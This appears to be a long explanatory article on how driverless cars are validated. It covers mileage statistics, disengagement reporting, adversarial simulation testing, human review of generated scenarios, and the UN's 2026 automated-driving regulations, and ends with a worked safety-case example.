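Software updates weaken the mileage evidence most, because strictly each new version starts again from zero miles. RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 cars covers about 1.8 million miles a month. If the company updated the software monthly, it could never show a failure rate below about one in 600,000 miles for any version, however many years the fleet kept driving. In practice most of the system stays the same after an update, so the old miles still provide some evidence, but the formula can't show how much. The new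 rules partly address this problem. Inside Global Tech lists seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation, that require a company to modify its driverless permit and drive more test miles.

The mailing-list contributor defends doing the calculation anyway, because assuming "invariance of everything" is the most generous case for the company. If a claim of safety fails even under that assumption, it was far too optimistic.

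### Millions of combinations

Coverage can also be measured in situations instead of miles. Suppose a company describes each drive by ten factors, such as weather, light, road type and traffic density, and gives each factor five levels. There are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. One car driving nonstop would need about 557 years to try each one for half an hour. At an average of 25 mph, California's 9 million miles amount to about 720,000 half-hour drives. Even if every drive had been different, they would have covered only about 7% of the combinations, and real drives constantly repeat the same few.

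Pairwise testing reduces the list by requiring only that every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of each other factor. Ten factors make 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, for 1,125 in total. A single drive covers 45 of these combinations, so a few dozen well-chosen drives can cover them all. At half an hour each, 40 drives take 20 hours. A car that fails whenever it meets rain at night will fail on at least one of those drives.

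Pairwise testing needs fewer drives because it ignores combinations of three or more factors. There are 15,000 ways to choose levels for three factors, and each drive covers 120 of them, so 40 drives cover at most 4,800, or about a third. The Tempe crash involved a pedestrian with a bicycle, darkness and a road without a crosswalk, and a pairwise set could easily have included each pair without combining all three. Pairwise testing may also try a combination only once, which is little help with a learned system that fails intermittently. It also covers only the factors and levels that somebody thought to list. Engadget reports that Zoox recalled over a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, and a pairwise set would not include smoke unless it was listed as a weather level.

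Test drivers on public roads encounter situations that nobody listed in advance, which is one of the better arguments for keeping them there. A simulated search for rare failures can try far more combinations, but only of things that engineers have built into the simulation.

### The end of disengagement reports

For over a decade, companies testing in California reported their disengagements every year. A reader could rank the companies by miles per disengagement, although the DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

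The department has described the count in two ways. Its press release refers to a safety driver taking control because of a technical failure or other concern, while its statement of reasons refers to any deactivation of automated mode, including routine and precautionary ones. Companies that followed different descriptions could report very different figures for the same driving.

Routes and drivers also affect the figure. Drivers have fewer reasons to take over on an empty suburban road than in a crowded city centre. Their instructions matter too. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and they do so 100 times, preventing one crash. The other tells its drivers to wait, and they take over five times, preventing three crashes. The second company's takeover rate is 20 times lower, but its software is more dangerous. A regulator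 that rewarded low counts would also reward companies whose drivers take over late.

The 2026 rules abolish the reports. The DMV accepted the industry's argument that many disengagements happen for discretionary or routine reasons. Companies testing with a driver must now file monthly reports of takeovers made in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. Those testing without a driver must report cars that get stuck in a traffic lane and need a person to retrieve or drive them. Both groups also report miles, crashes and hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more.

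A braking threshold is harder to manipulate than a judgement about why a driver took over, but the new category of system failure still depends on that judgement. In the Tempe crash, the software predicted the wrong path while running as its engineers had written it. If the driver had taken over three seconds earlier, it is unclear whether Uber would have called that a malfunction. The official list of causes includes software issues and the actions of other road users, which suggests that the category should be read broadly. A company that reads it narrowly could leave out some of the most important takeovers.

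### Replaying a takeover without the driver

When a test driver takes over, nobody sees whether the car would have stopped by itself or hit someone. Kalra and Paddock noted in 2016 that developers can analyse these incidents afterwards to estimate what would have happened. In a counterfactual simulation, engineers rebuild the recorded scene, remove the driver's intervention and let the software continue from that moment. They also simulate the other road users, then check whether there is a collision and at what speed.

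Waymo's 2020 analysis of this kind, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, covered 6.1 million automated miles around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. There were 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations added 29 that would have happened if the operator had not taken over. The rate was one contact in about 339,000 miles counting only the actual ones, or one in about 130,000 with the simulated ones included. Without the simulated contacts, the 3/n rule would describe the software and the operator together.

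The weak point of these simulations is how they model other drivers. Once the simulated car does something the real car didn't, the other drivers' recorded movements no longer apply. Engineers then have to assume how those drivers would have reacted, such as whether and how quickly an approaching driver would have braked. The further the simulation runs past the takeover, the more its result depends on these assumptions, and the company that benefits from a mild result usually chooses them. Running many versions with different reactions at least shows how much the result depends on them.

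Takeovers are still useful for finding defects, even though they are a poor way to compare companies, because a defect needs to appear only once for an engineer to start looking for its cause. A takeover marks when and where something seemed wrong to the driver, often before any sensor or rule would have flagged it. Within one company, where routes are the same and drivers get similar instructions, a sudden rise in takeovers after an update is also a useful warning. Companies can still use takeovers in these ways after California's change, but most precautionary ones, where a driver acted on a suspicion, will not be reported outside the company.

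### Driverless records in 2026

Waymo now has a large record of driving without a human driver, whose intervention could hide what the car would have done. Its cars had 69 reported crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The fleet grew, but its crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Of the 186 crashes in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was standing still, and just over 80% caused no apparent injury.

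Waymo reports no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, where it would expect human drivers to have 11 serious-injury crashes over the same distance. The 3/n rule puts the upper bound at one such crash in about 22 million miles, roughly a quarter of the human rate that Waymo uses. However, the newspaper found that fewer than 1% of the county's crashes this year caused a suspected serious injury, which suggests one crash rather than none. Different dates or definitions could explain the discrepancy. Even with one crash, the upper bound would be about 43% of Waymo's human figure, so the low number is unlikely to be due to chance.

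Waymo's record cannot show whether its death rate is better or worse than that of human drivers. Waymo says it has driven the length of Route 66 more than 110,000 times, which comes to over 260 million miles. That is close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies only to a record without deaths. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, which did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The human rate RAND used implies about three deaths over that distance, but three observed deaths are compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Excluding these deaths because the Waymo appeared blameless would mean also excluding crashes with blameless human drivers from the human rate.

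Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher who compiles the California crash data, thinks automated vehicles are probably safer than human drivers in most driving conditions, but only where companies currently run them. Experts told the newspaper that the records come from controlled environments with mild weather. Engadget reports that Waymo recalled its cars earlier this year after several drove into flooded streets. Sceptics add that companies have a reason to underreport or misclassify incidents, and Waymo itself produced the comparison with 11 expected crashes. Engadget also reports some outside support from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's cars had roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers last year.

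Waymo's record is also limited evidence of its competitors' safety. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the Los Angeles Times that the best systems collide less often than human drivers, but nobody can yet say the same of the industry as a whole. Tesla's cars have no lidar and run different software, so Waymo's 67 million miles in Los Angeles do not show how safely Tesla's cars would drive the same distance.

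## Computer-generated driving tests with people as judges

A simulator can stage a dangerous situation on demand, so testers don't have to wait for one to occur on the road. In automated testing, a program chooses and runs the scenarios, and it can find in hours a failure that a fleet might rarely meet in years of driving. People then decide whether the failures it finds are real, instead of watching a car for hours in case something happens.

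### Searching for failures

If a program picks scenarios at random, most simulated drives are as uneventful as real ones. Search-based testing, which engineers also call fuzzing, uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. Suppose the scenario is a car cutting in ahead of an automated taxi, and the engineers let three things vary: the gap, the other car's speed and how wet the road is. The program then works in rounds:

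1. It runs 100 random combinations.
2. It scores each run by the shortest time to collision, meaning the time until the two cars would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction.
3. It keeps the ten runs with the lowest scores and discards the rest.
4. It makes small changes to those ten, such as reducing a gap from 12 metres to 10, or combines the gap from one with the speed from another, and runs the new versions.

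After enough rounds, the score may reach zero, which is a collision.

This works when near misses lead towards crashes, but badly when a failure comes without warning. If the taxi's network misreads one pattern on the side of a van, similar patterns may produce normal drives, so the scores don't guide the search towards the fault. A search can also return the same crash hundreds of times with trivial differences. AutoFuzz, a tool described in *From Research to Practice* (2026), addresses this with a neural network that picks the scenarios most likely to cause a new kind of traffic violation. Practitioners who assessed the tool found it promising, but many of their own scenarios were recordings they couldn't freely alter.

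*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that a focused search found 291 collisions by two driving systems, starting from scenarios that had previously produced no failures. This is useful for engineers looking for faults to fix, but it doesn't show how dangerous the systems are in ordinary traffic, because the search was designed to find collisions.

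Adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to automated vehicles in 2018, partly accounts for how likely a failure is. A reinforcement learning program controls the tested car's surroundings, choosing at each moment what the nearby cars do. It receives a reward if the tested car crashes and a penalty for every improbable action, usually based on the logarithm of the action's probability. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities of successive actions, so the total penalty reflects how improbable the whole sequence is. A crash that requires one driver to take a one-in-1,000 action scores better than a crash that requires three drivers to do so independently, which has a probability of one in a billion.

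Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, ran a related experiment with a simpler reward of 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. Their network controlled the eight nearest vehicles, each with 33 possible actions every tenth of a second. In one resulting crash, three vehicles closed in around the tested car together. Real drivers would seldom do that by accident, but it earned the same reward as a more ordinary crash.

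### Making rare crashes frequent

Feng's team mainly wanted to estimate how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic without having to drive the enormous distances that road testing requires. They built a statistical model of human driving from large sets of recordings made in University of Michigan research programmes. In traffic simulated with this model, their test car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives of 400 metres.

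The researchers then trained a network to make the traffic more dangerous. Most vehicles still drove like those in the recordings, but at selected moments the network could make the vehicle that posed the greatest risk perform a hostile maneuver. Crashes became about 20,000 times as frequent. Training was difficult because almost every moment of driving is safe and gives the network nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore used "dense" reinforcement learning, which removes the moments when no action by the surrounding vehicles would noticeably affect the risk of a crash. In the experiment with eight vehicles, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, whereas a network trained on all the data did not.

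Simulating dangerous traffic more often than it occurs makes the crash rate far too high, so the testers have to reweight the results. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 100,000 drives in ordinary traffic, and the simulation makes it 1,000 times as frequent, or once in 100. In 10,000 simulated drives there are about 100 cut-ins. If the taxi crashes in 20 of them, the raw rate is one crash in 500 drives. But each crash should count as one thousandth of a crash, so the estimated rate is 0.02/10,000, or two crashes per million drives. If cut-ins were as rare as in ordinary traffic, testers would need about 10 million drives to see 20 such crashes.

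In general, if P(x) is the probability of a particular drive in ordinary traffic and q(x) is its probability in the modified traffic, the estimate from n drives is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the drives that ended in a crash

The table shows how many tests Feng and colleagues needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in modified traffic | Speed-up |
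|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

The first row is easy to check. An estimate within 30% at 90% confidence requires about (1.645/0.3)² ≈ 30 crashes, which takes 190 million drives at one crash per 6.3 million drives. Testing in the modified traffic took 91,000 drives, which would include about 290 crashes at its higher crash rate. It required more crashes because they had unequal weights, and a few with large weights can change the estimate substantially. This is why the method was only 2,100 times faster even though crashes were 20,000 times as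 frequent.

The track figures call for more caution, because nobody drove 25 million laps for comparison and the team used simplified models of other drivers to keep the number of tests manageable. The car was real, but the vehicles around it were virtual, and it received their positions by radio. The tests therefore examined how the car planned and drove, but not whether it could recognise what was in front of it. They would probably have missed a fault like the one in Tempe, where the software kept reclassifying a pedestrian.

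### When the model of other drivers is wrong

The weights come from P, the model of ordinary traffic, so any error in P carries over into the estimate. If real drivers make the dangerous cut-in five times as often as the model assumes, each crash should count for 1/200 instead of 1/1,000, and the estimated rate is a fifth of the true one. Running more simulations makes the estimate look more precise without correcting this error.

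Behaviour that is missing from the model altogether is a worse problem. If the model contains no drivers who reverse up a slip road, the simulation never produces the crash they would cause, and reweighting the results cannot correct for that. Feng's team call their method unbiased in the sense that it gives, on average, the same answer as their own model of natural driving. That model varied traffic and road layout but not, for example, the weather. It was also based on recordings of how people drive, and people may drive differently around a driverless car.

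The simulator can also be wrong. *SimFusion* (2026) ran the same scenarios in a simpler simulator and a more detailed one. The two agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but nearly all of that agreement was on scenarios the car passed. The car failed in both simulators in only 1.7% of all scenarios, and the simpler simulator missed failures found in the detailed one more often than the reverse. A high overall agreement rate can therefore hide disagreement about failures, the cases testers care about most.

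### Generated inputs that make no sense

A program that looks for failures will also find flaws in the test. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) measured how often this happens with image classifiers. The study used five generators, which alter or create images until a classifier gives the wrong label. The images showed handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and everyday objects. Through a crowdsourcing site, 220 people said which digit or object, if any, they saw in the resulting images. Two people judged each image, and every survey included an easy question to catch inattentive participants.

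The study also used two automated validators, networks trained to reconstruct images like those the classifier had learned from. A validator rejects an image as invalid if it reconstructs the image badly. The validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. The 78% is probably too high, since the researchers left out images on which the two people disagreed.

The validators wrongly rejected some images and wrongly accepted others. One generator added grey to the backgrounds of handwritten digits, which had always been black in the training images. The validators accepted only 35% of these images, while people accepted 81%, presumably because the grey didn't change which digit they saw. The validators accepted every image of everyday objects, but people rejected 40% of those from a generator called Sinvad, some of which were patchworks of realistic texture that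 didn't form an object. People also disagreed with each other on half of Sinvad's object images.

A valid image can still be a bad test if changing it also changes the correct answer. Sinvad started with images of house numbers showing a 5 and changed them until the classifier gave a different answer. People could usually read a digit in the result, but that digit was often no longer a 5, so the classifier might have been right. Of 100 errors that Sinvad reported on house numbers, people confirmed only about six. An engineer who trusted the raw count would have thought the classifier was much worse than it was.

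### Crashes that may not be the car's fault

A driving test can also fail a car unfairly by putting it in a situation that is too difficult. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls this a "false rejection". A car on a priority road normally assumes that drivers at stop signs will stop. If, for example, simulated drivers can ignore the signs at any time, some crashes will be unavoidable for any driver.

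Some of those crashes are still worth keeping, because real drivers do run stop signs, and a good driver sometimes anticipates it and slows down. Human judges should assess whether a careful driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe, which a simple rule about who had priority can't determine.

People can also spot defects in the simulated traffic. In *MARL-OT* (2025), users rated the realism of generated violations. One of the less realistic clips showed a simulated car crawling in front of the tested car as if to block it. The researchers checked the log and found that two other cars had collided ahead. One of the test's own rules, meant to stop the simulated car from hitting them, had slowed it almost to a standstill.

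How much of this checking is necessary depends on the generator. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) audited 169 failures from a driving fuzzer by hand. The reviewers disagreed with the fuzzer's label, such as "collision" or "red-light violation", in 13 cases and couldn't tell in 19. They confirmed the other 137 (81%). That is far better than Sinvad's record, but nearly one in five reported failures still had a label that an engineer couldn't rely on.

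### When people and programs judge the same drive

A generated test can also pass a drive that looks dangerous. Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, examined a widely used oracle that fails a car only if it leaves its lane. In their examples, one car ignores a speed bump and heads for solid posts at 50 km/h, and another crosses a red light. Both pass because they stay in their lanes.

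Fifty people watched simulated drives and rated their safety from 1 to 5. They watched on a screen, then through a virtual reality headset from outside the car, then through the headset from the driver's seat. They did this in two simulators, with and without obstacles on the road. In some later tests, they could also control the car's speed with a keyboard, while the car still steered itself.

People generally agreed with the oracle, rating drives that stayed in lane as safer than drives that didn't. But when the car left its lane, they rated the drive as much less safe if there were obstacles around, while the oracle could only record the same failure either way. Human judges can assess how bad a failure is, and can also notice a red light that nobody wrote a rule about.

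The ratings also changed for reasons that had little to do with the car. People felt safer when they could control its speed, even though it could still steer off the road. Participants aged 18 to 30 rated the simulations 17% more realistic than older participants did. People wearing the headset rated the drives slightly less safe, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Birchler and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human judgments vary with immersion, which is more than that result supports. Comments do suggest that the driver's seat made the simulation feel more real.

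The fixed order of the tests makes these effects harder to interpret. In each simulator, everyone saw the screen first and the driver's view last, and the speed control came towards the end of a session with 21 ratings and 23 written answers. By then people may have been tired or used to the simulator. A study that varied the order could separate the effects of tiredness and familiarity from those of the view or the controls.

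The study also measured how safe the drives looked but had no independent measure of how safe they were. A smooth drive that leaves too little room to brake might get a good rating, while a drive with jerky but harmless braking might get a bad one. Human ratings are better evidence about passengers' trust or a scenario's plausibility than about the chance of a crash.

In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap between people's verdicts and a program's. Their system uses language models to turn traffic laws into tests. For example, it adds a red light to a recorded approach to a junction and checks that the driving system slows down, so nobody has to specify the correct speed. Users agreed with the system's verdicts in 66.2% of cases. If the users were right, 14.8% of the verdicts were false alarms and 19% were missed violations. However, the users agreed only weakly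 with one another, scoring 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is therefore hard to say how many of the errors were the program's.

### How far to trust the judges

Judges may disagree because a scenario is ambiguous, but careless judging is also common enough to measure. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) asked 51 people to rate the realism of 12 videos and excluded seven raters for inattentive or biased answers. The remaining 44 agreed substantially and rated the generated scenarios as nearly as realistic as recorded ones. Excluding such raters is reasonable, but it makes the reported agreement higher than a test team would get if it kept everyone's ratings.

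A rating form's design can influence the answers. In *From Particles to Perils* (2026), 30 experienced drivers rated the movements of surrounding vehicles in 12 videos and had to explain any rating below "neutral". The explanations help engineers find out what looked wrong, but requiring them only for low ratings makes those ratings more work, which could tempt a tired or hurried rater to be generous. Asking for a reason with every rating would remove that incentive.

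A high agreement rate can be misleading when reviewers pass nearly everything. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which generates scenarios for language-model agents instead of cars, two annotators reviewed 160 scenarios. They passed 95.9% of them on average and agreed 91.9% of the time. Those figures imply 13 rejections and 13 disagreements, so the two never rejected the same scenario. Two people who each rejected a few scenarios at random would have agreed about as often. The scenarios may well have been good, but the review gives little evidence that the annotators could reliably recognise a bad one.

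One way to check this is to plant scenarios known to be faulty and count how many the reviewers reject. This also helps with fatigue, because reviewers who catch fewer of them later in the day need a break. Fatigue matters because generators produce so many scenarios. At one minute each, 10,000 would take one person about 167 hours to review. The agent study's annotators saw only a sixth of the automatically expanded scenarios. A team with limited time would probably do best to review every type of reported failure and a random sample of the passes, since reviewing only the failures would miss dangerous drives that the oracle marked as passes.

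### Scenarios drafted by language models

Language models have made scenarios much easier to write. An engineer can describe a situation in plain English and get back code that a simulator can run. However, *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a draft can follow the format and still describe something implausible. In *Text2Scenario* (2025), 87.31% of the drafts written by GPT-4, a model from 2023, were executable, compared with nearly all of those written by human experts. Judges also rated 23 scenarios on whether the traffic behaved normally, and their ratings were fairly consistent, with a score of 0.76 out of 1. This score isn't directly comparable with the one from Liang's team, which used a different measure.

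Another way to check a draft is to compare it with one that a person wrote. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) used this method for 50 crash reports that a language model had converted into scenarios. According to the study, the human version is a reliable reference only if the people who write such versions strongly agree with each other.

Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026), in *AutonomyLens*, propose using language models throughout testing. A developer says what to test, and a model drafts a structured scenario for review. Another component translates the scenario into commands for a particular simulator. After the run, a model compares the vehicle's behaviour with what was happening around it, suggests possible causes of any failure and proposes further tests. In their example, a drone searches a forested canyon for a missing person. If it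 loses the person near dense trees when the wind gusts and satellite positioning gets worse, the system would suggest variations such as stronger gusts or an earlier loss of positioning.

Agrawal and colleagues propose an early-stage design for AutonomyLens and report no evaluation of it. They say that automating this kind of work could reduce validation effort by 50% to 80%, but that figure comes from initial interviews with practitioners.

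They want developers to treat everything the models produce as a suggestion. This is sensible, but it depends on reviewers being willing to disagree with a fluent explanation, and automation bias makes that less likely. The proposal's best protection is that each explanation should cite specific events and times in the record, and offer alternatives when the evidence is unclear. A reviewer can then check whether the gust came before the drone lost its target.

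Language models could review the scenarios as well as draft them. *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness* (2025) tests how reliably they judge the realism of driving scenarios, but on only one dataset. The drafting and reviewing models may also make the same mistakes as each other, as with pseudo-oracles.

Bug2Scenario, which audited the 169 failures, has tested a similar division of work on driving software. It creates variations of a known failure so that engineers can check whether a software update has fixed the cause. A language model suggests the changes, fixed rules turn them into a simulator file, and people use the records of each run to judge whether the original cause is still there. Their judgment matters because a new failure can be unrelated to the old one. In one case, a model given only the type of failure turned a collision into a red-light violation.

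Cao and colleagues compared their method with a language model working without the extra guidance. The share of variations that clearly kept the original cause was 6.7 percentage points higher with their method, a difference that could have been chance (p = 0.104). The improvement was statistically significant only when they included borderline cases, which were the hardest for the reviewers to judge (10.6 points, p = 0.011).

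## Combining simulation, track and road tests: the United Nations rules of 2026

Simulation and road tests have different weaknesses, so each can make up for some of the other's. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Both require manufacturers to use simulation and road tests, along with track tests, audits and monitoring after release. They share their technical requirements and differ mainly in legal force.

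### Who has to comply, and when

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that such regulations bind the countries that apply them, and that these countries recognise one another's approvals. A manufacturer needs an authority's approval before it can sell a vehicle type in those countries. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, shows that the regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

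UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules were expected to take effect about a month after the vote. But according to a United Nations treaty notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the text of Regulation No. 185 on 28 July, and member countries have six months from the notice to object. The regulation therefore can't enter into force before late January 2027.

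Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States, China and Canada. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), twelve parties voted for the regulation and three abstained. It puts no duties on manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory should start a process to adopt some or all of it, or explain in writing why it can't. China has described a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving and that NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027.

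Both sets of rules apply to systems that do all the driving within an operational design domain, including those that may ask a person in the car to take over. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group for the American car industry, published the most detailed commentary, which goes through the January draft section by section. Negotiators amended the draft in May, so the adopted wording may differ in places.

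The draft required a system to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" but did not define that driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes guidance under which each manufacturer explains how it determined the standard, and no approach is presumed better than another. One option is a computer model of a driver. An older UN rule on automated lane keeping contains two such models, which *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025) examines.

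### What each kind of evidence is for

In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks. The table lists what each source of evidence can contribute.

| Evidence | What it can show | Human judgement it depends on | Weakness it offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the safety management system | Whether the company looks for hazards, trains staff and controls software changes | An auditor decides whether staff really follow the written procedures | Tests examine one version of the software, while an audit covers how the company will handle the next |
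| Virtual tests | How the system behaves in thousands of variations, including dangerous ones | Scenario designers choose the variations, and engineers decide whether the simulator is accurate enough | Track and road tests cover few situations |
| Track tests | How the real sensors, brakes and software perform in a staged situation | Test engineers choose the runs, and an assessor decides whether they are representative | Simulators simplify the physical world, and public roads rarely repeat a hazard exactly |
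| Road tests | How the system copes with real traffic | Test drivers decide when to take over, and reviewers decide what each takeover means | Designers can stage only situations they have thought of |
| Monitoring in service | How often things go wrong over a very large distance | Analysts decide which events matter and what caused them | Tests before release are too short to measure rare failures |

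An audit before the Tempe crash could have found some of Uber's problems that a driving test would miss, such as its weak supervision of drivers. But a company with good procedures can still build a poor system. The Alliance also complains that the draft didn't specify how often audits should take place or what qualifications auditors need.

The draft also allowed, but did not require, authorities to run their own confirmatory tests. Suppose an assessor picks 20 scenarios at random from those the manufacturer says its car can handle. If the car fails in 5% of them, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If it fails in 1%, the chance is only 18%. Confirmatory tests can therefore expose a manufacturer that has greatly exaggerated its results, but they are unlikely to find rare faults.

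After release, manufacturers must report serious events to the authorities. The draft's thresholds included injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow. The Alliance argues that the injury threshold could cover someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that the towing threshold could cover a minor knock that breaks a sensor. These are fair objections, since reporting minor events wastes effort, but thresholds that are too high would hide early warnings.

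Near misses can also give early warnings. The European Commission presented the UN working group with research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a study of human drivers in the United States. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, given one crash and one normal drive, ranking them by the distance to the vehicle ahead would rate the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

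Crashes are so rare that most alarms would still be false. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of crashes and wrongly flags 20% of normal drives, and one drive in 100,000 ends in a crash. It would then flag about 25,000 normal drives for every crash it caught. Near misses are more useful for noticing that a fleet's driving has changed than for judging a single drive.

### What makes a virtual test credible

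A driving simulator combines models of the sensors, the vehicle's brakes and steering, and the other road users, and any of these models can be wrong. Engineers first check that the program solves its equations correctly. They then need physical tests to find out whether the equations match the real world.

For each comparison, a team stages a scenario on a track and recreates it in the simulator with the speeds, positions and road surface it measured. The team needs to compare more than passes and failures, because agreement on the passes can hide disagreement about the failures, as it did in *SimFusion*. More informative measurements include how far away the car detects a pedestrian, when it starts to brake and how much room is left when it stops.

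The team should decide how much error it will accept before it sees the results, and set aside some track runs that it doesn't use to adjust the simulator. Otherwise engineers can tune the simulator to reproduce the runs they already have without making it more accurate for any others. The runs must also match the conditions the claim covers, because runs on a dry afternoon don't test how the simulator handles headlights reflecting off a wet road.

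The size of the error then determines which simulated passes count. If the simulator can misplace the car's stopping point by 2 metres, a simulated stop 3 metres from a pedestrian is good evidence that the real car would miss her, but a simulated stop 1 metre away is not.

The draft went further and asked for the qualifications of individuals who work on the simulation. The Alliance calls this "extremely prescriptive" and wants assessors to look at whether the outputs are reliable. Where physical runs exist, comparing the simulation's outputs with them is clearly better evidence than a CV. But a team might simulate thousands of scenarios and compare only a few dozen with physical runs. For the rest, an assessor depends on the judgement of the people who built the models, so it seems reasonable to ask for some evidence that they are competent.

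### An illustration: pedestrians who cross at night

The following example uses invented figures to show how a manufacturer might support a claim in a safety case that the vehicle yields to pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk at night.

An assessor can't test that sentence until the manufacturer makes it more precise. The manufacturer limits it to lit city streets, speeds up to 30 mph, and dry or wet roads without snow or fog. "Yields" means that the car stops or slows enough to leave the pedestrian a safe gap whenever a competent and careful driver could have done so. The argument is that the car detects the pedestrian early enough, predicts that she will enter its lane, and brakes in time. In Tempe, Uber's car detected the pedestrian early enough but failed to predict that she would enter its lane.

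**Simulated variations.** Scenario designers vary the car's speed (five levels), the pedestrian's walking speed (four), direction of crossing (two), street lighting (four), shade of clothing (three), what the pedestrian carries or pushes (four), what blocks the view (three) and whether the road is wet (two). This gives 5 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 11,520 scenarios. The car fails to leave a safe gap in 70 of them. Reviewers conclude that in 52 of these, no careful driver could have left a safe gap, because the pedestrian steps out from behind a van at the last moment. The other 18 all involve someone pushing a bicycle. Engineers retrain the system and run all 11,520 scenarios again. The 18 failures disappear and no new ones occur.

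The team stages 60 of the scenarios on a test track with a moving dummy. Half are spread across the whole range of scenarios, and half are ones in which the simulated car stopped with the least room to spare. On a dry track, the measurements match the simulation. On a wet track, the real car starts to brake 6 metres later than the simulated one because the simulator did not model glare from the road surface. Engineers correct the simulator, check it against new track runs and repeat the wet scenarios, and in some of them the car now stops too late.

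The manufacturer decides to limit the car to 25 mph on wet nights. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay t before it brakes and a constant deceleration a, needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

With a delay of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 24.7 metres to stop from 30 mph and 18.1 metres from 25 mph. The lower limit saves 6.6 metres, slightly more than the car loses by braking late, and the car passes when the team repeats the scenarios at the new speed.

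**Road observations.** Test drivers supervise the car at night until 600 pedestrians have crossed in front of it outside a crosswalk. They take over four times, and in replays the car would have stopped safely each time. If the assessor accepts the assumptions behind the replays, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of one failure in 200 crossings. This is weak evidence by itself, because a fleet that meets 50,000 such crossings a month could fail 250 times a month and still be within the bound.

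An assessor notices that the list of variations includes no wheelchair users. The manufacturer adds them to the simulation and the track tests, but none of the 600 pedestrians on the road used a wheelchair. The safety case records that no evidence from public roads supports this part of the claim.

From its tests, the manufacturer predicts one near miss in 10,000 crossings, or five a month for the whole fleet. It agrees to reopen the claim after any collision with a crossing pedestrian, any near miss with a wheelchair user, or any month with at least ten near misses. If the prediction is right and near misses are independent, about 3% of months will have ten or more by chance. If the true rate is three times as high, about 93% of months will. Once the claim is reopened, reviewers would study the recordings, add any new kind of crossing to the simulation, and decide whether the cars should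 stop driving at night in the meantime.

### The dispute over safety cases

The main argument for this approach is that no fixed list of tests can cover every situation a car will meet. A manufacturer that knows the list can also train its system to pass those tests. In a safety case, the manufacturer has to state exactly what it claims, so that someone else can look for what is missing. At the June session, associations of carmakers and parts suppliers said the approach ensures a high level of safety and leaves room for innovation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Their members would benefit from that flexibility, but AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles in North America, also supports the approach.

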